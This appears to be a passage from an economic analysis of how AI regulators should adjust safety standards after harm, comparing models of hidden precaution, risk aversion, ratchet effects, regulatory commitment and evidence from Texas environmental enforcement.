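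Finally, the argument assumes that the regulator cannot create the missing incentive with money. *Dynamic Incentive Regulation of Diffuse Pollution* (2018) shows how a regulator could do so, in a model where it cannot observe whether firms are controlling their pollution and the law limits how much it can charge them at any moment. Each firm pays a constant tax and receives rebates once pollution has been low for long enough. In the running example, a payment of 6 after a period without harm would supply the missing incentive while leaving the standards at 7 and 3.

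The example also simplifies real cases by leaving out discounting, so the developer cares as much about next year's compliance costs as about this year's budget for reviewers. If the developer valued a dollar of next year's costs, including damages, at 80 cents, the gap would have to be 15.

The example also assumes that the regulator draws the same conclusions about the danger whether or not the developer was careful, so the evidence supports 7 and 3 in both cases. In practice, an accident at a company that everyone thinks is careless may show only that it was careless, while an accident at a careful company suggests that the technology itself is dangerous. Inducing precaution could then widen the gap that the evidence justifies and reduce the overreaction needed.

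The last simplification is that there are only two periods. In the second, the regulator can no longer threaten the developer with a later standard, so an adaptive standard gives the developer no reason to take hidden precautions then. A regulator that wants care every year has to keep renewing the threat, even against a company that has already had several accidents and has little left to lose.

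### Repeated losses and the size of the firm

There seems to be no published proof that an adaptive safety standard must overreact, but economists have proved related results about other penalties. The closest is in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010), which deals with this problem of renewing the threat. It studies a manager whose firm occasionally causes a loss, such as an oil spill, that falls on society because it is larger than the manager can pay. Constant effort by the manager, which nobody else can observe, makes losses less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. The paper derives the best long-term contract between the manager and a "principal", who could be an investor, an insurer or society at large.

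The contract gives the manager a stake in the firm's future through payments that depend on the firm's record, and each loss reduces the value of that stake. If neglecting safety benefits the manager by B and raises the frequency of losses by Δλ, the manager makes the effort only if each loss reduces the stake by at least B/Δλ. In the running example, this minimum corresponds to c/Δ = 4/0.2 = 20. Biais and colleagues prove that the best contract uses exactly this minimum, because exposing the manager to more risk than necessary is inefficient.

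Limited liability restricts punishment because the manager's stake cannot fall below zero. Suppose the minimum punishment for a full-size firm is 20 and the manager's stake is worth 50. A first loss reduces the stake to 30, and the firm keeps its size. If a second loss followed immediately, the stake would fall to 10, which is too little to cover another punishment of 20. The contract therefore halves the firm. In a firm half the size, the manager gains only half as much from neglecting safety, so a threatened punishment of 10 is enough.

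Shrinking the firm after a loss is wasteful, because the firm is profitable even allowing for the losses it causes. Everybody in the model knows how often losses occur when the manager makes an effort, and the contract ensures that the manager does. A loss is therefore bad luck, and the evidence alone would not justify any change. The contract shrinks the firm only to preserve the incentive for care. In that sense it overreacts, though by reducing the firm's size rather than by raising a safety standard.

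The contract also rewards a good record. Unless expansion is cheap, the firm may grow only after it has gone long enough without losses, and the manager is paid only after a longer period without them. Where expansion is cheap but the firm can grow only very slowly, repeated downsizing eventually reduces it to nothing, even though its manager was careful throughout. If it can instead grow quickly relative to how often losses occur, it keeps growing, but more slowly than it would if outsiders could observe the manager's effort.

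Biais and colleagues interpret their contract as a possible regulatory tool. They suggest that banks and insurers should have to shrink if large losses leave them with too little capital, and that managers' pay should depend on long track records and fall after large losses. A regulator of AI developers might similarly limit how many customers a company could serve after repeated incidents. The comparison is limited because the contract relies on payments to the manager that an AI regulator would not normally control, and it assumes that both sides can commit to it permanently. Still, it shows that a threat can continue to induce precaution after several accidents if the regulator reduces the scale of the risky activity as the firm's stake falls.

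### Investigating harm before release

One form of hidden precaution is investigating whether a product is dangerous. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) examines how later regulation affects this effort. One of its motivating examples is OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team.

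In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. Every dollar spent on investigation makes successful development less likely. If the investigation succeeds, everyone learns how harmful the product is. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product or allow it and impose a fine of up to the firm's whole profit. If the regulator doesn't know the harm, it can investigate, and it may also have the power to ban the product without proof. The regulator gives weight to consumers and to the fines it collects for them, but none to the firm's profits.

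Figueroa and colleagues prove that the firm does not investigate at all under any combination of fines, investigation budget and power to ban that makes the regulator's own decisions efficient. If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total benefit, an efficient regulator allows the product when nobody knows how harmful it is. The firm can then only lose by finding out, since the discovery may bring a fine or a ban. If the expected harm is larger than the total benefit, an efficient regulator bans the product unless somebody shows that it is safe enough. Although this ought to encourage the firm to investigate, the firm would gain nothing by saving its product from the ban, because the fines needed to get this regulator to investigate efficiently take the firm's entire profit.

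To make the firm investigate, the regulatory regime has to depart from what would be efficient once the product is on the market. This can work if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, provided that the regulator can ban products without proof and that its fines and investigative resources are limited. If the expected harm is lower than the benefit, no combination of these tools works, because the regulator would allow the product anyway.

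Even where the distortion works, it may not be worthwhile. In the paper's numerical examples, the product's total benefit is 2, half of which goes to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but inducing it to do so would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so under the best regime it spends nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, distortion becomes worthwhile. Under the best regime, the regulator then bans the product if nobody can establish how harmful it is, even though its benefits exceed its harm on average, and the firm spends 38% of its resources on investigation, against an ideal of 43%. At an expected harm of 2.46, the best regime reduces the regulator's own chance of discovering the harm from the ideal 64% to 45%, to give the firm more reason to fear an unjustified ban.

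In these results, as in the running example, a regulator that always makes the best decision after the event gives the firm too little reason to be careful beforehand, and distorting that decision is worthwhile only when enough harm is at stake. But the useful distortion in the running example is a harsher response to harm, whereas here it is a harsher response to ignorance and a milder one to bad news. An earlier draft, *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025), recommends leniency towards a firm that produces proof of harm itself.

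The difference matters for AI developers because their hidden precaution includes both kinds of effort. Reviewers who act on alarming accounts prevent harm, and a threat to tighten the rules after an accident gives the company a reason to employ more of them. Testers look for dangerous capabilities before release, and if their reports could trigger the same tightening, the company would have a reason to employ fewer of them. An adaptive standard that overreacts should therefore respond to harm that has occurred, not to dangers that the developer found and reported before anyone was hurt.

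The model has limits as a guide to AI. It deals with products, such as asbestos or lead paint, that firms cannot easily modify once they discover the harm, whereas an AI developer can often add safeguards or withdraw a feature. It also assumes that investigation results automatically become public. Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that firms able to hide their findings might behave differently, and that the regulator would probably become more cautious in response.

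When two firms compete for a market that only one can win, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because diverting resources to investigation could make it lose. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. If the better-funded product nearly always wins, two competing firms spend nothing. If luck plays a large enough part, each spends about 29%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is about 50%, slightly higher than with the monopolist.

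## Reasons to tighten less than the evidence warrants

In the running example, the developer cares only about its average costs and doesn't worry about what the regulator might learn from its good performance, and changing the rules costs nothing. Economists who drop these assumptions often conclude that a regulator should practise *attenuation*, deliberately changing a standard by less than the evidence warrants. Some of their arguments hold up better than others when precaution is hidden.

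### A risk that nobody will insure

A petrol station owner can insure against fire, but not against a new rule requiring better underground tanks. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, searched insurers' product lists and the standard textbooks, asked people in the industry, and found hardly any cover against changes in the law. The main exception is liability insurance, which protects a policyholder if courts become more generous to victims, at least until the insurer raises the premium.

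Shavell's main explanation is that a new rule affects all policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against car theft, and each car is worth $25,000 and has a 1% chance of being stolen. Thefts are independent, so reserves of $12 million are almost certain to be enough. If the insurer instead covers losses from a new rule that has a 1% chance of being adopted, it needs the whole $1 billion, because every policyholder would claim if the rule were adopted. With reserves costing 4% a year, the premium would have to be five times the expected loss. Shavell concedes that this cannot be the full explanation, since reinsurers and investors could in principle share the risk.

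In his model, the government discovers with probability q that an activity is harmful, and then requires a certain level of care. If firms dislike risk and cannot insure, the best standard is above zero but below x*, the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Setting the standard slightly below x* barely raises this total but noticeably reduces the risk firms face.

In the running example, a developer with 30 in collectible damages takes the hidden precaution whatever the standards are, so harm occurs with probability 0.1. The evidence supports standards that cost the developer 7 after harm and 3 after no harm. Cutting the cost after harm by 0.1 removes about 5% of the variance in its compliance costs, at an expected distortion cost of 0.0005γ. Cutting it by 1 removes 44% of the variance but raises the expected distortion cost a hundredfold, to 0.05γ. Some attenuation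 is therefore worthwhile for any developer that dislikes risk, though perhaps not much.

Shavell reaches a similar result for liability. If the government responds to its discovery by making firms pay for harm, the best damages are less than the harm, and they are zero for sufficiently small harms if victims are risk-neutral. He also mentions that the standard could stay at x* if the government paid firms' costs of meeting the new rule.

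The weak point here is that q is fixed. Firms can't affect the likelihood of the change in the law, so a milder change doesn't weaken their incentive to prevent it. Under an adaptive standard, by contrast, harm triggers the change, and the developer's precaution affects the probability of harm. A developer with 16 in collectible damages takes the precaution only because the evidence-based gap of 4 brings the amount at stake to exactly 20. If the regulator narrowed the gap to 3.9, the precaution would save the developer 0.2 × 19.9 = 3.98 and still cost it 4. The developer would drop the precaution, and society would lose 16 to slightly reduce the developer's risk.

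Risk aversion makes overreaction more costly, but it also makes a given threat more effective, so less overreaction is needed. Suppose, as a common approximation, that a developer would pay r/2 times the variance of its costs to eliminate the risk, where r measures its risk aversion. With 10 in collectible damages and a gap of 4, it has 14 at stake. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 14², or about 41, without the precaution, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 14², or about 18, with it. If r is 0.11, the developer values this reduction in risk at 1.3, on top of the 2.8 that the precaution saves it on average. The total of 4.1 exceeds the precaution's cost of 4, so the developer takes the precaution without any overreaction by the regulator.

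### When the victims bear more of the risk

Shavell assumes that victims either don't mind risk or can insure themselves once the danger is known. Franzoni (2019), in *Legal Change in the Face of Risk Averse Subjects*, drops that assumption. Before anyone knows how dangerous an activity is, potential victims face the risk of not knowing how much harm to expect. A regulator can reduce that risk by being stricter than usual if the danger turns out to be high and laxer than usual if it turns out to be low.

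Whether the regulator should narrow or widen the gap depends on which side finds additional risk harder to bear. Let c be a firm's compliance cost and ℓ the amount that each victim would pay to be rid of the danger. Let ρ measure aversion to risk, for firms (F) and for victims (V). If bad news raises both c and ℓ, the regulator should narrow the gap when

ρ(F) × [c(bad news) − c(good news)] > ρ(V) × [ℓ(bad news) − ℓ(good news)]

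and widen it when the inequality is reversed. The number of victims affects the ordinary cost-benefit calculation but does not appear in this condition. What counts is how much each of them stands to lose. A danger that would cost a million people a few dollars each gives the regulator little reason to go beyond the cost-benefit standard, but a danger that would ruin or kill its victims gives it a strong one.

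Franzoni gives the example of a common food found to be heavily contaminated. If the sellers are mostly large companies that are indifferent to risk, the authorities should destroy stocks and increase monitoring beyond the point that cost-benefit analysis recommends. He thinks this partly justifies the overreaction that tends to follow public scares. It is overreaction in the sense used here, because the gap is wider than the news about the danger alone justifies. But its purpose is to insure the victims, and it would be worthwhile even if the regulator could observe every precaution.

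A second case, which may matter for a fast-moving technology, is when the danger proves greater than expected and safety measures prove cheaper. A stricter standard then reduces risk for both firms and victims, because it takes away some of the firms' unexpected gain and protects victims from an unexpected loss.

### How risk-averse AI developers are

According to Shavell, publicly held firms that face a modest change in a safety rule need "essentially no attenuation", because their shareholders can spread the risk across many investments. The developer with an r of 0.11 would pay nearly $1.4 million to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $5 million. That might be reasonable for a start-up with little cash, but it would be absurd for Alphabet or Microsoft.

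Companies do buy insurance and avoid some gambles. Franzoni lists several explanations, including the costs of bankruptcy, the expense of raising money in bad times, and managers whose pay depends on results. These apply most to developers that must repeatedly raise money from investors. They could also apply to a large company if the new rule kept its main product off the market, because that would be a large change. Limited liability instead encourages a company near bankruptcy to gamble, because its owners would keep the gains and leave much of the loss to creditors and victims.

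Risk aversion is a poor reason to soften a rule that costs the richest developers a small share of their profits. If the harm is death or serious injury, Franzoni's condition probably favours a stricter response, because the victims cannot spread that risk. A softer rule is easier to defend for smaller developers that a strict one might put out of business.

### Learning from accident records

In the published version (2018) of their work on accident records, Guerra and Hlobil conclude that courts should demand more care from people who have had an accident, and should relax the standard of due care for first-time offenders to learn more about them.

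In the earlier example, half the people have a 15% chance of an accident and the other half a 5% chance. If a laxer initial standard doubled both figures, an accident would still raise the probability that somebody belongs to the dangerous half to 75%, but one person in five would have an accident instead of one in ten. A clean record would also become more informative, lowering the probability to about 44% instead of 47%. The court could then fit the second-period standards more closely to the two groups.

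Obtaining this information requires more accidents, so the 2015 draft by Guerra and Hlobil also allowed for a stricter initial standard. The information is valuable when the groups differ greatly, but when they hardly differ, the court may do better to prevent accidents in the first period. People left to themselves would produce too little of this information, because they don't count the benefit to others, who can use each accident to estimate their own risk. Guerra and Hlobil prefer negligence to strict liability because a court can use the initial standard to correct this shortfall.

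Their model is meant for accidents that happen very often. It would be a bad guide to rare disasters, where a court that set a laxer standard for a developer's first AI model would gain information by allowing the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the court would also learn little about how they differ.

The resulting liability standard is adaptive, but an accident matters only as evidence. If investigators traced an accident to a cause that gave the court no information about the person responsible, the court would leave that person's standard unchanged. By contrast, the contract that Biais and colleagues derived shrinks a firm after repeated losses even though everyone knows they were bad luck. A regulator who wants only to learn would also tighten the standard after a near miss or an alarming test result, whereas one who wants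 to preserve incentives should avoid penalising a developer for reporting either.

The two purposes diverge further as experience accumulates. If a court is already 99% sure that somebody belongs to the dangerous half, another accident raises the figure only to 99.7%, which justifies hardly any change in the standard. But the incentive a developer needs does not shrink in the same way. Suppose that, after years of experience with AI models, an accident justified a gap of only 1 instead of 4. To get the developer with 10 in collectible damages to take the precaution, the regulator would have to add 9 instead of 6, and the expected distortion cost would rise from 1.62γ to about 3.65γ. So the regulator may need to overreact most once a technology has become familiar.

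### The ratchet effect

A regulator also learns from good performance, which can discourage firms from performing well. If a factory cuts its emissions far below the legal limit, the regulator may conclude that cleaning up is cheap and lower the limit. A factory that expects this has a reason to do only what the law requires. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

*The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) models a regulator that sets a minimum level of pollution control without knowing what it costs the firm. The firm also pays an emissions tax set by another authority. If control is cheap enough, the firm does more than the standard requires to reduce its tax bill, which reveals its costs. When the firm considers only the present, the regulator should start with a lax standard, so that more firms reveal their costs, and then tighten it. It tightens the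 standard even for firms that did only the minimum, because it would learn nothing more from them by staying lenient.

A firm that looks ahead may hide its low costs by doing only the minimum at first. It pays more tax now in return for a more lenient standard later. It may also exceed the standard by less than it would like, to pass for a firm with higher costs. A lax initial standard still reveals some of the firms with the lowest costs, but fewer than it would if firms did not look ahead.

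For an AI developer, damages could serve the same function as the tax. Suppose a developer discovers a safety technique that would save it 1 in expected damages, net of the technique's cost. If using the technique openly would lead the regulator to add requirements costing 3, the developer will not use it. If the regulator had promised to add requirements costing no more than 0.9, the developer would have used it. Ambec and Coria similarly note that, in their model, more firms would reveal their costs if the regulator could commit to tightening less than those costs justify. A regulator that is free to decide anew each time cannot credibly make that promise.

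Ambec and Coria's evidence comes from Sweden, which has taxed nitrogen oxide emissions from large boilers since 1992 and returns the revenue to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. Counties and environmental courts separately set emission standards for individual boilers. Using records of 739 boilers from 1980 to 2012, Ambec and Coria found that the authorities had revised 60% of the standards for taxed boilers and 41% of those for untaxed ones. When they controlled for size, industry and the time since the last revision, taxed boilers were about 20% to 30% more likely to face a revision. The first revision was also about 40% more stringent for taxed boilers, but across all revisions the tax made no clear difference to stringency.

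Among the taxed boilers, those that beat their standard by more than the median were more likely to have it revised. Ambec and Coria could measure a larger tightening only for boilers already running when the tax began. For that group, there is weak statistical evidence that installing equipment to reduce emissions led to milder revisions, perhaps because the authorities wanted to reward the investment. So Swedish firms that performed well had some reason to expect stricter rules, but the data do not establish whether any of them cut emissions less as a result.

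The ratchet effect is a weaker objection to overreaction than it first appears, because the regulator in the running example tightens after harm and relaxes after a good record. It still weakens the incentive if a good record also convinces the regulator that safety costs the developer little. Suppose the regulator therefore raised the standard that follows a year without harm from 3 to 5 and left the standard after harm at 7. The gap would fall from 4 to 2, and a developer with 10 in collectible damages would have only 12 at stake instead of 14. To protect the incentive, the regulator has to avoid raising the standard for developers with good records, even where their low costs would justify it.

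### When changing the rule is itself costly

Every revision of a rule takes up officials' time, provokes lobbying and requires new monitoring. In *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, Zhao (2000) studies how an agency should set an emission limit when it is unsure how harmful the pollutant is and later changes will bring such burdens. Even without uncertainty, these burdens keep the new limit closer to the old one. Uncertainty about the harm strengthens this effect if the agency can continue in the same direction but cannot reverse a change. Tightening now gives up the chance to wait for better information, so the agency should move in small steps. It should be even more cautious if its first move will fix the direction of all later ones.

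The result is less clear-cut if changes are equally hard to make in either direction, as they may be when industry and campaigners are both ready to fight changes they oppose. Uncertainty then makes the agency more willing to move in one direction and less willing to move in the other. The favoured direction depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. In Zhao's simplest case, where all of them are quadratic, uncertainty favours permitting more pollution.

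If standards are hard to reverse, overreaction does more harm, but it may also be unnecessary because a lasting rule is a greater threat to the developer. Setting a standard of 12.4 after harm, when the evidence supports 7, costs society 14.58γ each year, or about 73γ if the regulator cannot undo it for five years. But suppose that the standards set after the first period would last three years, with the same compliance costs each year. The evidence-based gap would then cost the developer 3 × 4 = 12. With damages of 10, the developer would have 22 at stake, which is enough to make it take the precaution without any overreaction.

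The regulator could even change the standard by less than the evidence warrants. A gap of 2.5 a year is smaller than the 4 a year that the evidence supports, but over four years it adds up to the required 10. Small steps can therefore still create strong incentives if they last long enough and the developer expects to remain in business.

### A limit that moves with the regulator's beliefs

Developers often know more than regulators about what their technology can do, and a regulator may not know what developers are likely to find out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for rules that work tolerably well however the developer learns. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a developer decides how far to take it, for example how much computing power to use in training an AI system. The developer learns privately as it goes and cannot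 undo what it has developed. Whatever the evidence, it wants to go at least as far as the regulator would like, perhaps because other people would suffer most of the harm.

The danger is a developer that is optimistic enough to continue but not enough to satisfy the regulator. Suppose the next step would bring both the developer and society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe, but would cost the developer 10 and society 90 if it is harmful. The developer continues as long as it puts the probability of harm below 50%, but society would want it to stop above 10%. When the developer's estimate is between 10% and 50%, its willingness to continue is therefore no evidence that it should.

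Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple rule gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and can then develop at no extra charge up to a hard limit. Because development below the limit is untaxed, a developer that receives bad news stops only when the regulator would also want it to stop. The limit restrains a developer that is only weakly optimistic. A tax that rose steadily with development would not, since each stage that passed without a disaster might make the developer just confident enough to pay for the next, and in the worst case the resulting losses have no bound.

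If the regulator is also learning, the limit with the best guarantee depends only on the regulator's own beliefs. It should rise as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and fall as the regulator becomes less confident. It should not rise merely because the developer has become more optimistic. Under this rule, the regulator tightens exactly as much as the evidence warrants, which makes its expertise very valuable.

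However, the model has no hidden precaution. The developer decides how far to take development, which the regulator can observe, but cannot spend money to make a given level of development safer, so the limit does not need to encourage such spending. In the running example, the developer with 10 in collectible damages would still neglect the precaution under a limit that followed the evidence. Payments after harm can reduce the conflict between developer and regulator, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that capped payments do not remove it.

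### How the assumptions determine the answer

The table shows how far a regulator should tighten under each set of assumptions. "Evidence" includes what the regulator has learned about both the danger and the cost of safety.

| Main assumptions | Tighten more than, less than or exactly as the evidence warrants? | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution is hidden; damages and the evidence-based gap together are too small to induce it; the developer believes the threat | More | Running example |
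| Firms dislike risk and cannot insure against new rules; they cannot affect the chance of a change; victims are insured or indifferent to risk | Less | Shavell |
| Bad news about the danger puts more risk on each victim than on each firm, allowing for how much each dislikes risk | More | Franzoni |
| Accidents are frequent and reveal who is dangerous; courts can verify care | Exactly, possibly after a laxer start | Guerra and Hlobil |
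| Good performance reveals that compliance is cheap; firms look ahead; the regulator can commit itself | Less | Ambec and Coria |
| The danger is uncertain and the regulator cannot reverse a change | Less, in small steps | Zhao |
| The regulator can observe and limit development but does not know what the developer may learn; there is no hidden precaution | Exactly | Koh and Sanguanmoo |

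## Whether regulators carry out the threat

A threat to overreact induces precaution only if the developer expects the regulator to carry it out. Once harm has occurred, a regulator that cares about public welfare has a strong reason not to.

### The temptation to back down

By the time harm occurs, the developer has already made its decision about the precaution. In the running example, lowering the standard from the threatened 12.4 to the 7 that the evidence supports saves society 14.58γ. The developer would also prefer 7, so both it and the regulator want to drop the threat.

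If a developer with 10 in collectible damages foresees this, it expects a gap of 4 instead of 10, so it does not take the precaution. Society loses 16, even though the regulator chose the best standard available at the time. Economists call this *time inconsistency* because a plan that is best in advance is no longer best when someone has to carry it out.

A regulator that makes up for doubtful credibility with a bigger threat makes the threat even harder to believe, because carrying it out costs more. Suppose the regulator carries out its announced policy half the time and otherwise follows the evidence. To make the developer expect a gap of 10, it must add 12 to the evidence-based gap, rather than the 6 that would be enough if it always carried out its policy. It therefore announces standards costing 17.8 and 1.8. The expected distortion cost doubles to 3.24γ, and the cost of carrying out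 the threat after harm quadruples from 14.58γ to 58.32γ.

### Tying the regulator's hands

A legislature can write both standards into law before the developer decides. This works if the burden of changing the law afterwards outweighs the benefit. In the example, going back to 7 would save society 14.58γ, so the burden has to outweigh that saving.

Texas does something similar with environmental penalties. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) reports that the state's administrative code fixes how much a firm's past violations raise its next penalty. The formula did not change between 2012 and 2020. Officials can choose which plants to inspect, but they have much less discretion over the penalties.

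An automatic trigger goes further, because the stricter standard takes effect without any new decision. Officials who want to be lenient must then act, and defend doing so soon after people have been hurt. They may still avoid the trigger by finding that an incident was not serious enough or that the model did not cause it. A trigger based on a number of deaths leaves less room for this than one based on "serious" incidents, although officials can still dispute the cause. However, automatic triggers prevent the regulator from using what it learns. If the accident showed that the danger called for a standard of 9 instead of 7, a trigger set at 12.4 would still impose 12.4.

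A regulator without such constraints might still carry out the threat to protect its reputation. Suppose it faces the same situation every year with a new model, and that no developer will believe it again once it has backed down. Being believed is worth 16 − 1.62γ a year, the net gain from overreaction over evidence-based tightening. If the regulator values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, all future gains together are worth nine times that amount. It therefore carries out the threat if

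14.58γ ≤ 9 × (16 − 1.62γ), which means γ ≤ 4.9.

A regulator that could bind itself would find overreaction worthwhile up to a γ of 9.9, so reputation supports the threat in only about half that range. For an official who expects to leave soon and values next year's gains at half of this year's, reputation supports the threat only up to a γ of about 1. Reputation is also hard to build when harm is rare, because the regulator has few chances to show that it will carry out the threat.

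### Appointing a stricter regulator

Another remedy is to appoint someone who will want to carry out the threat. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that society can gain from a central banker who puts more weight on fighting inflation than the public does. *How Green Should Environmental Regulators Be?* (Heyes and Kapur, 2010) applies the idea to pollution.

In the model, a polluting firm and an outside supplier invest in cleaner technology, and the regulator then decides how much the firm must reduce its pollution. The regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, but whoever sets up the agency can decide how much weight it gives to environmental benefits relative to costs, for example through its rules for cost-benefit analysis. If regulation has no effect on research, the best regulator gives both equal weight, but otherwise some bias is usually better.

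The best direction of bias depends on who develops the technology. A firm that develops its own invests too little because of the ratchet effect. A regulator biased towards the environment can correct this, provided that the bias makes the firm spend more on research. An outside supplier with strong bargaining power invests too much, because better technology leads to a stricter standard, which raises the fee the supplier can charge. The polluter then wastes more money on research it will never use, to bargain down the fee. In that case the regulator should be biased against the environment, as long as a greener regulator would make the supplier spend even more. The second case may be common, since Heyes and Kapur cite an estimate that outsiders take out 80% of the world's patents for pollution control.

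Their model does not include hidden precaution. In the running example, making both standards stricter by the same amount would do little, because the gap between them would not change.

| Type of regulator | Standards after harm and after no harm | Gap | Precaution taken? | Expected distortion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 and 3 | 4 | No | 0 |
| Adds 5 to every standard | 12 and 8 | 4 | No | 12.5γ |
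| Multiplies every standard by 2.5 | 17.5 and 7.5 | 10 | Yes | 14.6γ |
| Reacts too strongly to harm and to its absence | 12.4 and 2.4 | 10 | Yes | 1.62γ |

A regulator that multiplies every standard by 2.5 induces the precaution, but the distortion cost is nine times what is necessary, because the regulator is also much too strict when no harm has occurred. Appointing such a regulator is worthwhile only if γ is below about 1.1. The best appointee would be someone who infers too much from accidents and slightly too much from years without harm.

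Even then, the appointment has to last. Heyes and Kapur assume that nobody can change the regulator's bias once research has begun. A legislature that can dismiss an official for imposing a standard of 12.4 is as tempted to back down as a regulator that sets the standard itself.

### Overreaction that nobody planned

Regulators may overreact to accidents even without a policy designed to make them do so. One explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an example, so a vivid accident makes the danger seem greater than it is. More generally, people tend to overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones. Hindsight may add to the pressure. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, describes a common belief after crises that officials should have known about the problem and fixed it in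 advance. She calls this "policy regret" and notes that it tends to come with an impulse towards major reform.

Another explanation is political and does not require anyone to misjudge probabilities. Politicians who oversee an agency cannot follow its daily work, so they intervene in response to outside signals of risk, such as accidents in the news. These signals are one-sided, because accidents attract attention while unnecessary safety rules do not. They are also crude, because politicians may not be able to tell from news of an accident whether the agency made a mistake or was unlucky. This kind of oversight can lead agencies to regulate rare hazards too strictly and common ones too leniently.

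Both explanations predict the same pattern, so observing it does not establish which is right. A better test would compare how agencies with more and less political independence respond to similar accidents. If the cause is political, the more independent agencies should overreact less. If officials misjudge the danger, independence should make less difference.

On either explanation, the reaction may depend more on publicity than on the amount of harm. A single shooting linked to a chatbot may lead to new rules, while thousands of small frauds that do more total damage may not. Developers then have the most reason to prevent harms that make headlines. They also have a reason to keep harms out of the headlines, which costs less than preventing them.

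Unplanned overreaction can still induce precaution if the developer expects it, but not otherwise. Suppose politicians add 12 to the standard that the evidence supports after half of all harms, and add nothing after the other half. A developer that knows this expects a gap of 4 + 6 = 10 and takes the precaution. The expected distortion cost is 3.6γ, twice what it would be if politicians always added 6.

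If the developer thinks politicians will react only a quarter of the time, it expects a gap of 7 and does not take the precaution. Society loses the 16 the precaution would have been worth and bears an expected distortion cost of 10.8γ, because harm is now three times as likely and politicians still overreact to half of it. This outcome is worse than evidence-based tightening for any value of γ.

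For the threat to work, the developer's own precaution must also make the reaction less likely. If politicians would tighten the rules anyway, perhaps because of an accident at another company, the threat gives the developer no reason to spend the 4.

### What happens in quiet years

Rules can also become too lax when nothing goes wrong. *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation* (Aizenman, 2009) models a country that has opened up its financial system and does not know how likely a crisis is. Spending on regulation makes a crisis less likely, and the majority decides how much to spend. Some people are certain to lose money in a crisis, but each member of the majority has only a chance of losing.

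Suppose that in a crisis 30% of people would certainly lose and each of the other 70% would have a 20% chance of losing. The average chance of losing is then 44%, but members of the majority face only a 20% chance. The majority therefore counts less than half of the average loss and chooses too little regulation.

Each quiet year leads people to think that a crisis is less likely, and the majority may eventually stop paying for regulation. With these figures, the majority would stop when the perceived probability was still more than twice the level at which regulation would cease to be worthwhile for society. The perceived probability falls faster when people know little about the risk at the outset, as with a new technology. It falls faster still if the public cannot see how hard the regulator is working, because people may mistake the results of its effort for a sign that the danger was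 small.

The politics of offshore drilling in the United States followed a similar course. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which officials from the offshore regulator testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with regulation. Between 1996 and 2009, only one did, and it was mainly about drilling on land.

Aizenman adds that an unexpectedly costly crisis may instead lead to too much regulation. Those harmed would include entrepreneurs whose projects would never receive funding. Nobody knows who they are, so they have little influence on the decision.

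Rules that are too lax in quiet years and too strict after a crisis widen the gap between the two standards, but most of the widening may come in quiet years, when it is worst for society. Suppose the standard after no harm in the running example fell from 3 to 1 and the standard after harm stayed at 7. The gap would be 6, so the developer would have only 16 at stake and would not take the precaution. Society would bear an expected distortion cost of 1.4γ without getting the precaution in return. Even abolishing the standard after a quiet year would raise the gap only to 7. Lax standards in quiet years therefore cannot induce this developer to take the precaution unless the standard after harm also becomes stricter than the evidence supports.

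### Evidence from repeat offenders

The best evidence that firms respond to such threats comes from environmental enforcement, where regulators treat firms with bad records more harshly. Leisten and Vreugdenhil studied 7,379 plants in Texas between 2012 and 2020, such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, that had to comply with federal laws on hazardous waste and water pollution. The state scores each plant on its last five years of violations and inspections, and gives each firm the average of its plants' scores. A bad firm score leads to more inspections and higher penalties at every plant the firm owns.

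Most of the violations were procedural lapses, such as storing toxic waste incorrectly. A firm avoids them through constant attention and usually cannot fix them by buying equipment. This attention resembles hidden precaution, except that an inspector can find and count the lapses.

Inspectors visited an average plant with a clean record in 28% of years, and one with scores among the worst 1% in 44% of years. Comparing each plant with itself over time, Leisten and Vreugdenhil found that a move from the best record to the worst was associated with about 0.8 fewer violations per inspection. This association does not establish cause and effect, since inspections depend on past violations and also reveal new ones. They therefore estimated a model in which each firm weighs the savings from negligence against current penalties and future scrutiny.

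They used the model to simulate raising the average chance of inspection by ten percentage points. For firms with several plants, directing the extra inspections by each plant's own record made the social cost of violations 55% lower than spreading them without regard to records. Directing them by the firm's overall record made it 76% lower. About 9 of those 76 percentage points came from sending inspectors to plants that respond more to scrutiny. The other 67 or so came from firms taking more care because a violation at one plant would bring more scrutiny to all of them.

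Leisten and Vreugdenhil argue that regulators would probably send inspectors where they do the most good even without a binding rule, but that the larger effect depends on a credible threat to punish the whole firm. Their result is therefore good evidence that a credible threat can induce care, but it is not evidence of overreaction, because a violation at one plant justifies some of the extra scrutiny of the firm's other plants. Firms with many violations at one plant tended to have many at their others, with a correlation of about 0.5.

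The study also supports the claim that scrutiny must depend on a firm's own conduct. In Leisten and Vreugdenhil's simulations, cracking down on randomly chosen plants made the social cost of violations 19% higher than spreading the same inspections evenly.

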